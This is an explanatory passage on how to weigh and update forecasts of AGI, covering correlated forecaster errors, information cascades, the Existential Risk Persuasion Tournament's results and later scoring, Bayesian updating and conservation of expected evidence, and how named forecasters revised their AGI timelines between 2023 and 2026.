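Ten forecasters whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 with each other give about as much information as 1.8 independent ones (10/5.5). Adding more people hardly helps, because the effective sample size can never exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation, and here that limit is 2.

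| Number of forecasters | Worth if r = 0 | Worth if r = 0.1 | Worth if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 1.98 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 2.00 |

Nobody knows how strongly the errors in different people's AGI forecasts are correlated, because measuring errors requires knowing the right answer. Agreement is not a good guide to this correlation, since forecasters may agree because they share a mistake or because they are all right. But when a survey reports the views of a thousand people, it helps to know where they got those views, because a second group with different sources may add more information than another thousand people with the same ones.

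### Double counting and cascades

When people defer to each other, their opinions become more correlated. Suppose Ruth asks three colleagues for their probability of AGI by 2035. Maya has read a long report and says 70%. The other two thought 40% until they talked to Maya, and now say 60%. Ruth averages the three answers and gets 63%, but their opinions before they talked would have averaged 50%. Without knowing it, she has given Maya's opinion 78% of the weight instead of a third. If Maya then hears that the others mostly agree with her and becomes more confident, she is counting her own opinion as new evidence.

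A cascade is a more extreme case, in which people stop contributing evidence altogether. Suppose several people each have one private clue about whether AGI will come early or late, and each clue is right two times out of three. They announce their conclusions in turn, and everyone hears the earlier conclusions but not the clues behind them. The first two people have clues that point to "early", and say so. The third person's clue points to "late", but two clues outweigh one, so she sensibly says "early" too. The fourth person learns nothing from her announcement, because she would have said "early" whatever her clue was. He therefore also says "early" whatever his own clue is, and so does everyone after him.

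A thousand people could then all agree because of just two clues. When the first two announcements match, there is a one in five chance that both are wrong, and the same chance that all thousand people are wrong. If everyone had announced their own clue instead, the majority would almost certainly have been right. The group can go wrong even when everyone in the line reasons well, because they share their conclusions but not their evidence.

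This is the main reason for people to share their independent views, even when they expect the average opinion to be more accurate. Some people who work on AI risk argue that discussion should consist mostly of such views. They say that constant deference leaves a group with fewer new ideas. They also say that beliefs become vaguer as they pass from person to person, because people can rarely explain a borrowed conclusion as well as the person who first reached it.

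But someone who states an independent impression shouldn't necessarily act on it. Ruth can tell Henrik that she gets 2035 from her own reasoning and 2040 once she allows for what others think. If Henrik is collecting opinions, he should count 2035, because the later date already reflects the views of people he may also have asked. The later date is a better guide to whether Ruth will retrain for another job.

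Keeping the two figures apart would have solved the problem with Maya, since Ruth would have heard 70%, 40% and 40%. It removes the correlation that comes from copying conclusions, but it can't make people fully independent, because they still read the same things. Ruth's own reasoning uses arguments she got from other people, and she can only guess what she would think if she had never heard their conclusions. Her friends also influence which objections she hears and which she takes seriously.

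### What one's own reasoning adds

The third premise is close to the truth if all that matters is the accuracy of the date Ruth gives today. Suppose the average forecast is typically wrong by five years and Ruth's is wrong by ten, and that the errors are unrelated. The most accurate combination gives her view 20% of the weight and is typically wrong by about four and a half years. If her errors have a correlation of 0.5 with those of the average, her view should get no weight. A correlation that high is quite possible, since most of what she knows about AI comes from people whose forecasts are already in the average.

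Someone who works out her own forecast can use the reasoning for other things. If she has only copied a date from a survey, she will have to wait for another survey whenever something important changes. She also needs some knowledge of AI to choose whom to defer to. An average is only as good as the opinions that go into it, and if everybody in a group defers, there are no independent opinions to average.

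She could start from an average of several groups' forecasts and look for particular reasons to move away from it, without studying machine learning from scratch or building her own model. The forecasters have often thought of those reasons already, and she can find out by reading their explanations. That will teach her more than further thought about whose opinion deserves more weight. Someone can compare experts for months without learning anything about AI, even though it can feel like humble and careful work.

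### What Aumann's theorem requires

A result by the mathematician Robert Aumann seems to make disagreement irrational. As Bostrom and colleagues state it, two rational people who start from identical prior probabilities must have the same present probabilities if those present probabilities and their rationality are common knowledge between them. Common knowledge is a strong condition. Ruth must know Henrik's probability, Henrik must know that she knows it, she must know that he knows this, and so on without end.

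When two people reach agreement as the theorem describes, their shared estimate can be higher than both of their earlier ones, rather than the average. Suppose Ruth and Henrik both start at 50% for some claim, then her evidence takes her to 60% and his separate evidence takes him to 70%. Their odds are now 3 to 2 and 7 to 3. Because they started at even odds and their evidence is independent, they can multiply these to get 7 to 2, or about 78%. Both should move up to that figure because each has learned from the other's estimate that there is more evidence in favour than they knew of.

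The theorem also doesn't require Ruth to adopt the opinion of anyone who disagrees with her. It doesn't apply if they started from different priors, or if she doubts the other person's reasoning or suspects them of exaggerating. Bostrom and colleagues note some scepticism about its relevance to practical disagreements, and find the assumption of identical priors particularly problematic. People who disagree about AGI often do start from different priors, with some seeing it as one more technology and others as something closer to a new species.

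The theorem does rule out Ruth and Henrik still disagreeing if they started from the same beliefs, know each other's current views perfectly and regard each other as fully rational. If they can't resolve a disagreement, at least one of these conditions has failed, and it is worth finding out which.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which gave 169 people who disagreed about the future a financial incentive to persuade one another. About half were superforecasters, and most of the rest were specialists in AI, nuclear war, climate or biological risks. Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, says in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that his team spent about six months on definitions because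 earlier writers had used "AI risk" to mean anything from annoyance to extinction.

The tournament had four stages, in which participants made their own forecasts and then revised them while working in teams. They had to write out their reasons, and each team summarised its members' arguments. Participants could win prizes for persuasive explanations as well as for accuracy.

It is hard to reward accuracy about 2100, because nobody could collect the prize for decades, or ever if humanity died out. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that ordinary tournaments suit such questions badly for reasons like these. For questions about years after 2030, the organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts and predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those who best predicted the others'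 forecasts got the highest scores. According to a summary that the institute wrote with Rose Hadshar, there is evidence that people who do well at this are also more accurate about the near future, but nobody knows whether the same is true for the distant future.

The final forecasts in the tournament were far apart. In the table, a catastrophe means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction includes any fall in the population below 5,000. The figures are medians, and "experts" on the AI questions means the AI specialists.

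| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |

People with high reciprocal scores, which measure how well they predicted other people's forecasts, gave lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of the superforecasters put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.088%, and the top fifth of the AI experts, who were only five people, put it at 0.24%. The scores may be a weak reason to trust these lower figures. Hadshar explains that superforecasters scored better than the experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and that the two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a small community and have discussed forecasts with one another for years, so their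 scores may reflect familiarity with each other's views more than skill at predicting events.

### Why so few minds changed

Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if participants were carefully weighing evidence as Bayes' rule requires, but less so if they mostly looked for evidence that supported their existing views. On that explanation, they would do so more freely about distant events, where nobody would soon prove them wrong. Participants who were very worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried everyone else was about the long run.

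Some participants blamed the format. In comments on the announcement, one said his team consisted of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames and that notes were hastily written. He said replies often took more than a week, and by then he had forgotten the discussion. Another said he had never changed his mind through written comments like these and wished there had been calls. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was worried about AI, thought the organisers had spread the debate over too many questions. He also didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he met only a fraction of the participants.

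Better discussion might not have helped much. When the institute asked a few of the forecasters again in May 2023, after the release of GPT-4, most kept their old views. In a smaller project that year, participants had far more discussion, but their views still converged little.

The experts in the tournament were not a typical sample of their professions. A commenter reported that 51% of them dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Someone who defers to these experts is therefore partly deferring to that movement.

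The figures may also depend on how the organisers asked for them. Members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when asked for odds (one in some number) than when asked for percentages. One of the institute's employees thought the effect would be weaker among the participants, who had more practice with probabilities or had already considered the subject. Nobody had tested this, so a reader should be wary of treating a figure like 0.38% as exact.

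Scott Alexander describes in *The Extinction Tournament* (2023) how he responded to these results. He had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%, about ten times the experts' figure. He felt some obligation to defer to them, because he wants people who reject vaccines to trust the experts, and it seemed hypocritical to exempt himself. But McCluskey's account of the sceptics' arguments made him take them less seriously. He lowered his figure only to between 20% and 25%, and noted that the participants had mostly refused to change their minds too.

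### Who turned out to be right

Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) compares the tournament's forecasts with the outcomes. By mid-2025, the institute knew the answers to 38 of the 172 questions. Four of these results concerned AI. Three were scores on the standard tests MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (understanding long texts). The fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to each of these outcomes.

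| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. On each of the four results, the experts' advantage was between two and four to one. Multiplying these together would give about 65 to 1, but that would require the results to be independent. All four depended largely on whether language models would improve quickly, so they are closer to one test than to four. They are good but not overwhelming evidence that the experts understood the near future of AI better.

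Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance. The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, but were closer to the truth only on AI. Their success on AI may therefore be partly due to a general tendency of specialists to expect a lot from their own field.

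The study supports some kinds of deference. Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over a typical individual, so their errors partly cancelled. Yet individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and another that extended the current trend, and even the median did not beat the second. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen, which such rules predict well. On questions like these, Ruth could have done as well by extending the current trend as by consulting 169 people.

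Some people who work on AI risk conclude that superforecasters' views on AI should carry almost no weight. They point to the superforecasters' poor record on AI and say that many superforecasters have hardly engaged with the arguments about what advanced AI could do. Defenders reply that being right about test scores does not make someone right about extinction or the economy, which also depend on how governments and companies respond. They accept that the results favour the experts on AI, but question how large the difference is.

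The study doesn't show whom to trust about the distant future. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of the risks by 2100. Ruth therefore can't use track records to justify adopting either the superforecasters' low estimates or the experts' high ones. She has some reason to give the experts more weight on AI over the next few years. For 2050 or 2100, she has little reason to favour either group, but averaging their estimates would hide a disagreement that she may need to plan for.

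The next large set of questions resolves in 2030. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he says so, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, but otherwise it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, and people will have almost as little reason to prefer one group as they do now.

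## How a forecast should change with evidence and with time

What Bostrom says about AGI by 2030 will be evidence for whichever group of forecasters thought he was more likely to say it. Ruth can weigh evidence about AI itself in the same way, by comparing how probable a result was under two views and moving towards the view that made it more probable.

Bayes' rule gives the size of the move, as it did for a persuasive argument:

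new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose Ruth sees a 30% chance that AI will progress fast over the next few years and a 70% chance that it will progress slowly. Her odds on fast progress are 3 to 7. An AI then runs a useful biology experiment from start to finish, which she considers twice as likely if progress is fast. Her odds become 6 to 7, and her probability becomes 6/13, or 46%. She has moved a long way but still thinks slow progress more likely.

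### What makes a result twice as likely

To say that a result is twice as likely under fast progress as under slow progress, Ruth needs to know what she would expect to see under each. She could easily skip the second and ask only whether the result fits the view it seems to support. If a company tries fifty experiments and publishes only the one that worked, the public will see something impressive whether progress is fast or slow, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

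Ruth needs only the ratio to update her forecast if she sees the result, but she needs the two probabilities themselves if she doesn't. If the experiment had an 80% chance of happening under fast progress and 40% under slow, its absence should lower her probability of fast progress from 30% to 12.5%. If the chances were 2% and 1%, the ratio would still be 2, but its absence should hardly change her forecast, because the experiment was unlikely under either view.

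An impressive demonstration should therefore have little effect on the forecast of someone who already expected it. Suppose Ruth was 95% sure she would see a certain demonstration this year. Whatever probability each of her two views gave it, seeing it can't raise her 30% above 32% (30/95) or lower it below 26%. If both views made the demonstration equally likely, her forecast shouldn't change at all. Henrik, who gave it only a 5% chance, may have good reason to change his forecast a lot, so two sensible people can react very differently to the same demonstration.

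People do change their beliefs when something they expected happens. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes reading a paper in which 25 AI characters in a simulated town organised a Valentine's Day party. Afterwards he felt more inclined to believe that we all live in a simulation. He counts this as a mistake, because a friend had told him months earlier that such simulated worlds were coming, and he had not doubted it.

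*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports that people revised their beliefs too much on weak evidence and too little on strong evidence, both in a controlled experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. If people who follow AI do the same, they will make too much of each week's announcements and too little of the rare result that ought to change their minds.

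### What the passing of time does

A year in which AGI doesn't arrive is evidence too. Suppose a forecaster puts 10% on each of the next five years and 50% on everything later. After two years without AGI, she has to drop the 20% she gave those years and scale the remaining 80% up to 100%. Her probability of AGI within the original five years has then fallen from 50% to 37.5% (30 out of 80), while her probability for the coming year has risen from 10% to 12.5% (10 out of 80). Someone who quoted only one of these changes could make her seem either more or less confident that AGI is near.

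Her median was at the end of year 5. How far two years without AGI move it depends on how she spread the later 50%. If she put 10% on each of years 6 to 10, her median moves one year, to the end of year 6. If she put 1% on each of years 6 to 55, it moves ten years, to the end of year 15.

At the start of 2027, Ruth and Henrik both gave 1 January 2035 as their median date for AGI. Suppose that AGI has not arrived by the start of 2030 and that neither has learned anything else. Ruth still thinks a breakthrough has an 8.3% chance of coming in any given year, so her median is still eight years away and now falls in 2038. Henrik thought AGI was unlikely before 2030, so its absence hardly surprises him, and his median moves only to August 2035. Ruth's probability of AGI by 2035 is now 35%, and Henrik's is 46%.

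A forecaster who gives AGI a constant 9.4% chance of arriving each year will always say that it is seven years off. This can be the correct response to an event that is equally likely to happen in any year, though critics often treat it as a sign that the forecaster has learned nothing. The forecast becomes harder to defend as the years pass. If the yearly chance really is 9.4%, there is a 50% chance of waiting more than seven years, a 25% chance of waiting more than 14 and only a 6% chance of waiting more than 28. After a wait that long, the forecaster should suspect that the yearly chance was lower all along.

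Someone who is unsure of the hazard should start lowering their estimate of it after the first year without AGI. Say Ruth thinks that AGI is either an easy problem, with a hazard of 20% a year, or a hard one, with a hazard of 2%, and gives each a 50% chance. Five years without AGI are much more likely if the problem is hard, so after five such years her probability that it is easy falls to 27%. Her hazard for the next year falls from 11% to about 7%. Her median arrival date, which was about eight years away when she started, is now 19 years away.

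Open Philanthropy published an analysis that makes this kind of update formally. It uses several probability distributions for how much time, research labour or computing power AGI will require, and shifts weight among them because nobody had built AGI by the end of 2020. Ruth shouldn't rely on elapsed time alone, though, because each year also brings news about AI. A year in which time horizons grew eightfold could easily shorten her forecast, even though AGI did not arrive.

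### Updates one can see coming

Ruth knows that she will learn more about AI, and she can often predict which way it will move her forecast. But her present probability must equal the average of the probabilities she might hold later, each weighted by how likely she is to hold it. This rule is called conservation of expected evidence.

Ruth began with a 30% probability of fast progress. The biology experiment had an 80% chance of happening under fast progress and a 40% chance under slow, so she should have given it a 52% chance overall. Seeing it raises her probability of fast progress to 46%, and not seeing it lowers that probability to 12.5%. Weighted by the chance of each outcome, the average is 0.52 × 46% + 0.48 × 12.5%, or about 30%, where she began. If the average had been higher, she would have had a reason to raise her probability before the experiment took place.

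A forecast can equal the average of its possible later values and still be more likely to move one way than the other. In an example Carlsmith wrote when GPT-6 was still hypothetical, someone thinks there is an 80% chance that it will be "scary smart". They will put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 50% if it is and at 10% if it isn't, so their present estimate should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. There is an 80% chance that this estimate will rise by eight percentage points and a 20% chance that it will fall by 32.

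Carlsmith worries about people who don't do this calculation. Before seeing GPT-6, someone might guess that they would put the risk at only 20% if it turned out to be scary smart, which makes their present estimate 18%. Then they see that the model is scary smart, take fright, and raise their estimate to 50%. Suppose they had agreed to sell a ticket that pays $100 in a catastrophe for $30, but only if GPT-6 was scary smart. They expected the ticket to be worth $20 by then, which would have earned them $10. By their new estimate it is worth $50, so they have lost $20.

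He believes he made this mistake himself. In 2021 he put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that the relevant kind of advanced AI would exist by then at 65%. Together these imply a risk of about 8% if such AI exists. When he imagined facing machines better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be considerably more worried than that. Soon afterwards he more than doubled his estimate.

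Conservation of expected evidence also limits how much anyone can expect to change their mind. If Ruth gives something a 1% chance, she can't also think it 60% likely that she will one day give it 2%. Her average later probability would then be at least 1.2%, since probabilities can't be negative. In general, the chance that a probability will ever grow x-fold is at most 1/x. Carlsmith applies this to the philosopher David Thorstad, who had put the risk of an AI catastrophe at one in five million. Someone with that estimate should think there is at most a one in 50,000 chance of ever reaching 1%. If seeing an impressive new model would raise their estimate to 1%, they should be almost certain beforehand that no such model will appear.

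The same limit applies to people waiting for a particular sign. Suppose a sceptic gives less than a 0.1% chance of catastrophe because no leading scientific journal has published the argument for it. If they see a 10% chance of such a publication, and it would raise their estimate above 1%, their estimate should already be above 0.1%. The limit also applies to people who are almost certain of catastrophe. Someone at 99.99% should see less than a 1% chance of ever dropping to 99%.

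People can even expect to become more worried about something they think probably won't happen. Carlsmith credits the researcher Katja Grace with the example of passengers on a river boat who think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and a 10% chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill them. They therefore put their risk of death at 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile ahead will say so. Most likely they will see no sign, and their estimate will rise to 10%. A person who expects AGI this century but thinks it will probably be safe may be in the same position, and could become steadily more worried until the danger has passed. But the missing sign justifies a rise of only two points. A passenger whose estimate jumps to 50% has either learned something else or started with the wrong number.

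This assumes that the later judgement will be better than the present one. A person with a phobia of flying knows that they will overestimate the chance of a crash once they are on the plane, so they shouldn't raise their estimate in advance. Carlsmith trusts his future judgement about AI more than his present judgement, because he will have seen more by then. He also warns against keeping an old estimate for the sake of consistency. Someone who realises that their 0.1% estimate was careless should correct it, even if by their earlier reasoning they were very unlikely to do so.

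### Why a median date may drift

Conservation of expected evidence applies to the probability of a fixed event, such as AGI before 2035, but not to a median date, which a forecaster can expect to move in one direction.

Ruth's forecast shows the difference. Over the first year, there is a 91.7% chance that AGI does not arrive, which lowers her probability for 2035 to 45.5%, and an 8.3% chance that it does, which raises it to 100%. The weighted average is still 50%. Her median moves one year later if AGI does not arrive and seven or eight years earlier if it does. On average it moves three to four months later, and Ruth knows this in advance but cannot prevent it by changing her forecast. The mean date would follow the rule, but forecasters seldom report one, because a small chance that AGI comes in a thousand years, or never, would dominate it.

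A commenter on *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* points out that the median wait between two events can differ from the gap between their median dates, even if every forecaster is consistent. Comparing someone's probabilities for the same year is a better way to tell whether they have changed their mind about AGI than comparing their medians.

### How much movement is too much

A forecaster's average change can be zero even if their forecast swings too much with every headline. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (2019), the economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin give a test for excessive swings that doesn't require knowing what the forecaster should have believed. It is based on the idea that people who keep changing their minds for good reasons should, on average, become more certain.

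One measure of a forecast's movement is the sum of the squared changes in its probability p. A matching measure of its uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For anyone who follows Bayes' rule from a sound starting point, the expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

For example, before tossing two fair coins, Ruth gives a 25% chance of two heads, so her uncertainty is 3/16. Half the time the first coin comes up tails and she drops to 0%, a movement of 1/16. Otherwise she goes to 50% and then to either 0% or 100%, a total movement of 5/16. The average movement is 3/16, the same as her initial uncertainty.

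Now suppose a forecaster's probability of AGI by 2035 goes from 30% to 50%, back to 30% and up to 50% again.

| Change | Squared change | Fall in uncertainty | Excess movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% to 50% | 0.04 | −0.04 | 0.08 |
| 50% to 30% | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 30% to 50% | 0.04 | −0.04 | 0.08 |
| Total | 0.12 | −0.04 | 0.16 |

The forecaster has moved three times and ended up less certain than before. This doesn't show that the forecaster made a mistake, because the rule concerns the average over everything that might have happened, and this is only one path. Two of Ruth's four possible coin results also gave more movement than the average, although she made no mistake.

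It isn't very unlikely for a perfectly rational person's forecast to go from 30% to 50%, back to 30%, and up to 50% again. The chance of rising from 30% to 50% can be as high as 30/50, or 60%, and the chance of falling from 50% to 30% can be as high as 50/70, or 71%. The whole path therefore has a probability of up to 0.6 × 0.71 × 0.6, or about 26%. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay used the same reasoning to show that repeated swings soon become suspicious. Someone who updates correctly has less than a 0.5% chance of making ten round trips between 20% and 30%.

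Augenblick and Rabin also give a general limit for a single path that ends in certainty. Starting from 30%, the expected movement is 0.21, so movement can exceed 4.2 at most 5% of the time. A tighter version of the argument lowers the limit to about 2.5. Each swing of 20 points adds only 0.04, so a forecaster would need more than 60 of them to exceed that limit. No single path can show that someone moves too little, because a rational person may see only small pieces of reassuring news. A commenter on *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* considers someone who sees a 50% chance of an AI catastrophe, spread evenly over ten years. As long as none happens, they should lower their estimate by only about a tenth of a point a week.

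The test works better on many paths at once. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than 3,000 forecasters who answered nearly 300 questions about world politics between 2011 and 2014, and found 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. Forecasters who revised too much on one question tended to do so on others. Prices on a large sports-betting exchange showed about the right amount of movement after they removed very rapid changes that looked like trading noise.

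They also prove that no comparable limit applies to changes in an estimate of a quantity, such as a date, unless the forecaster also reports how uncertain they are. Probabilities must stay between 0% and 100%, but dates have no such bounds, so a five-year move may be large for one forecaster and trivial for another. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* reports that several well-known forecasters moved to later dates in 2025 and to earlier ones in 2026. Nobody can tell from those dates alone whether the forecasters overreacted.

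### Small, frequent updates

The volunteers on Tetlock's team in the American intelligence tournament could change their forecasts whenever they liked, which left a record of how skilled forecasters update. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) studied 515 of them, who worked alone on 481 questions. The typical question stayed open for about three months. The average forecaster made an initial forecast on each question and revised it once, by 20 points.

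They divided the forecasters at the median for how often and how far each forecaster revised their forecasts, then compared the groups' accuracy on a separate set of questions. The scores in the table run from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2 for confident forecasts that are always wrong. On a yes-or-no question, always answering 50% scores 0.5.

| Updating pattern | Average error score |
|---|---|
| Small and frequent | 0.292 |
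| Large and frequent | 0.374 |
| Small and infrequent | 0.394 |
| Large and infrequent | 0.432 |

How often forecasters updated and how far they moved each time were separately associated with accuracy. The team's statistical model predicts a score of 0.36 for an average forecaster, 0.33 for one who typically moved by 10 points instead of 20, and 0.39 for one who moved by 31. It also predicts 0.33 for a forecaster who made 2.8 forecasts per question instead of 1.7. Forecasters who often re-entered the same number did slightly worse.

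The study gives evidence against making updates smaller. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's final forecasts with updates 30% smaller, errors grew by up to 4%. Updates 20% to 30% larger would have reduced errors by about 0.3%. People who made small updates did well mainly because their first forecasts were better, which left them less to correct. Those who updated often followed more links to the news, and although their first forecasts were no better than other people's, they improved as the question went on. Ruth would therefore gain more from starting with a careful estimate and checking the news regularly than from limiting each update to a few points.

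The recalculation suggests that forecasters slightly underreacted to evidence, but Atanasov and colleagues also applied Augenblick and Rabin's test, which showed that forecasts moved too much. Both results could be true if people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, as Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler found elsewhere. The tournament data don't establish that this explains the difference.

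In a randomized experiment, an hour of training made forecasters' updates 12% smaller and their forecasts more accurate. The training taught them to start from how often similar events happen and to combine several sources, but did not tell them to make small updates. The smaller updates accounted for an estimated 29% of the improvement.

Forecasts of AGI differ from these questions because news about AI often comes in large pieces, as when a company releases a model or a tester publishes new measurements. Atanasov and colleagues warn that small steps may be less successful where a few large pieces of news decide the outcome, as in drug trials. If both camps had agreed that a result would be decisive, a forecaster who moved by only two points after it would be making a large mistake.

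### Naming the evidence in advance

After a surprising result, people can usually find a reason why it supports what they already thought. They can make this harder by writing conditional forecasts beforehand, stating which results would change their minds and by how much.

In a 2025 pilot, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters to predict the pace of AI progress. The main question was whether progress would become at least three times as fast before 2029. This meant that effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would grow as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018 to the start of 2024. The participants then answered again, supposing that various AI abilities had appeared.

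| Condition | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI does better than human researchers at open-ended, month-long research projects | 20.5% | 18% |

The gap between the two groups shrank from 12 points to 2.5. METR concludes that this result would settle most of their disagreement about the speed-up. Nearly all of the change would come from the superforecasters. The result would barely change the typical expert's forecast, which is odd for such a large advance, unless the experts already expected it or thought other obstacles mattered more.

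The participants also considered what they would learn if AI scored above human level on RE-Bench, whose tasks take a person about a day. Neither the superforecasters nor the experts thought they would learn much, since many of them already expected this by 2027. One participant put the chance at 50% or more and added that developers would probably train their models for the test, even if unintentionally. An evaluator who knew in advance that people would learn little from the result could spend the money on a test whose result they can't already guess.

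If a panel of specialists had agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the participants would have disagreed even more about the chance of a threefold speed-up. The experts said the panel's agreement would make one more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more doubtful. The groups also disagreed about what a speed-up would lead to. For four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of world energy use within a year, the experts' median estimates were all above 18% and the superforecasters' were all below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher estimates when they supposed that progress had become three or even ten times as fast, but a gap remained. More evidence about the pace of AI research would therefore not resolve most of their disagreement about its effects.

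There were only 18 participants, and their answers sometimes differed by several orders of magnitude, so the medians could easily have come out differently. METR calls the results suggestive and says that the experts did not represent AI specialists in general. Some participants also seem to have understood the definition of a speed-up differently. The participants were predicting how they would react, and Carlsmith's experience suggests that such predictions may be wrong. Nobody can check them until one of the conditions has been met and the same people answer again.

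Ruth can do the same exercise with a notebook. She gives AGI by 2035 a 50% chance, and might decide that the most informative result would be an independent report, by the end of 2028, of an AI completing month-long research projects as well as people do. She gives such a report a 40% chance of appearing and thinks it would raise her forecast to 65%. Conservation of expected evidence then requires her to drop to 40% if no report appears, because 0.4 × 65% + 0.6 × 40% = 50%. If she would stay at 50% instead, either her present forecast should be 56% or the report would raise her forecast less than she thinks.

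It is useful to write down the disappointing case as well as the exciting one, because the absence of a breakthrough doesn't make the news. Ruth may reach 2029 without noticing that the evidence she was waiting for never came. She should also record what result would count and who has to publish it, so that she can't decide later that a weaker result was close enough. Two people can use the same method to look for questions whose answers would bring their forecasts closer together, and researchers have begun to score questions by how well they do this.

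## How forecasts of advanced AI moved from 2023 to 2026

Some forecasters keep a public version of Ruth's notebook. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland publish new dates every few months and explain what changed, and several others have given dated forecasts more than once. Their records are a better guide to how people revise a forecast than the median of a survey or website, because a median can also move when different people answer.

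A chart of well-known forecasters shows that during 2023 and 2024 most of them moved their predicted dates for AGI earlier. Forecasts made in 2025 gave later dates, and those made in 2026 gave earlier ones. The chart is rough because the analyst who drew it had to treat fairly different definitions of AGI as the same.

Forecasters may change a date because they have new evidence, because they corrected the model that turns evidence into a date, because they redefined the milestone, or because they changed their minds about how capable an AI must be to reach it. Only the first is news about AI, but a reader who sees just the new date can't tell which of these happened.

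### Kokotajlo and Lifland

Lifland explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the dates in *AI 2027* were close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when the group began writing it. His median had moved to 2028 by the time the scenario appeared, and it moved later still during 2025. Much of the 2025 delay came from correcting the forecasting model, which had not allowed for improvements getting harder to find. 80,000 Hours (2026) puts the effect of that correction at one to two years. The correction would have been justified even without any new AI releases in 2025.

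The group also switched its forecasts from a superhuman coder to an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. This is a slightly lower bar, so the switch alone should have brought the dates forward. But Lifland's median for the automated coder was 2032, later than the 2030 he had given for the superhuman coder.

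| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | What mainly changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | Model and milestone |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Evidence, and Kokotajlo's requirement |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 | Model, and the condition attached to the forecast |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 | Evidence |

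AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lists the reasons for the April change. Kokotajlo and Lifland had both thought that METR's time horizon was doubling every 5.5 months. Kokotajlo shortened this to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5, partly because new models had stayed on the fast trend and partly because METR had revised its test suite, which made the growth of older models look faster too. Kokotajlo also cut the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him.

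A simple extrapolation shows roughly how much each change affected Kokotajlo's forecast. The longest 80% horizon METR had measured by mid-April was 1.5 hours. With a doubling time of 5.5 months, the horizon would take 66 months to grow from there to three working years. With a doubling time of 4 months, it would take 48 months, and lowering the requirement to one working year would cut this to 42. The lower requirement therefore accounts for about a quarter of the total reduction, or just over a third if it is applied before the shorter doubling time. These are not the group's own figures, because its model assumes that later doublings come faster.

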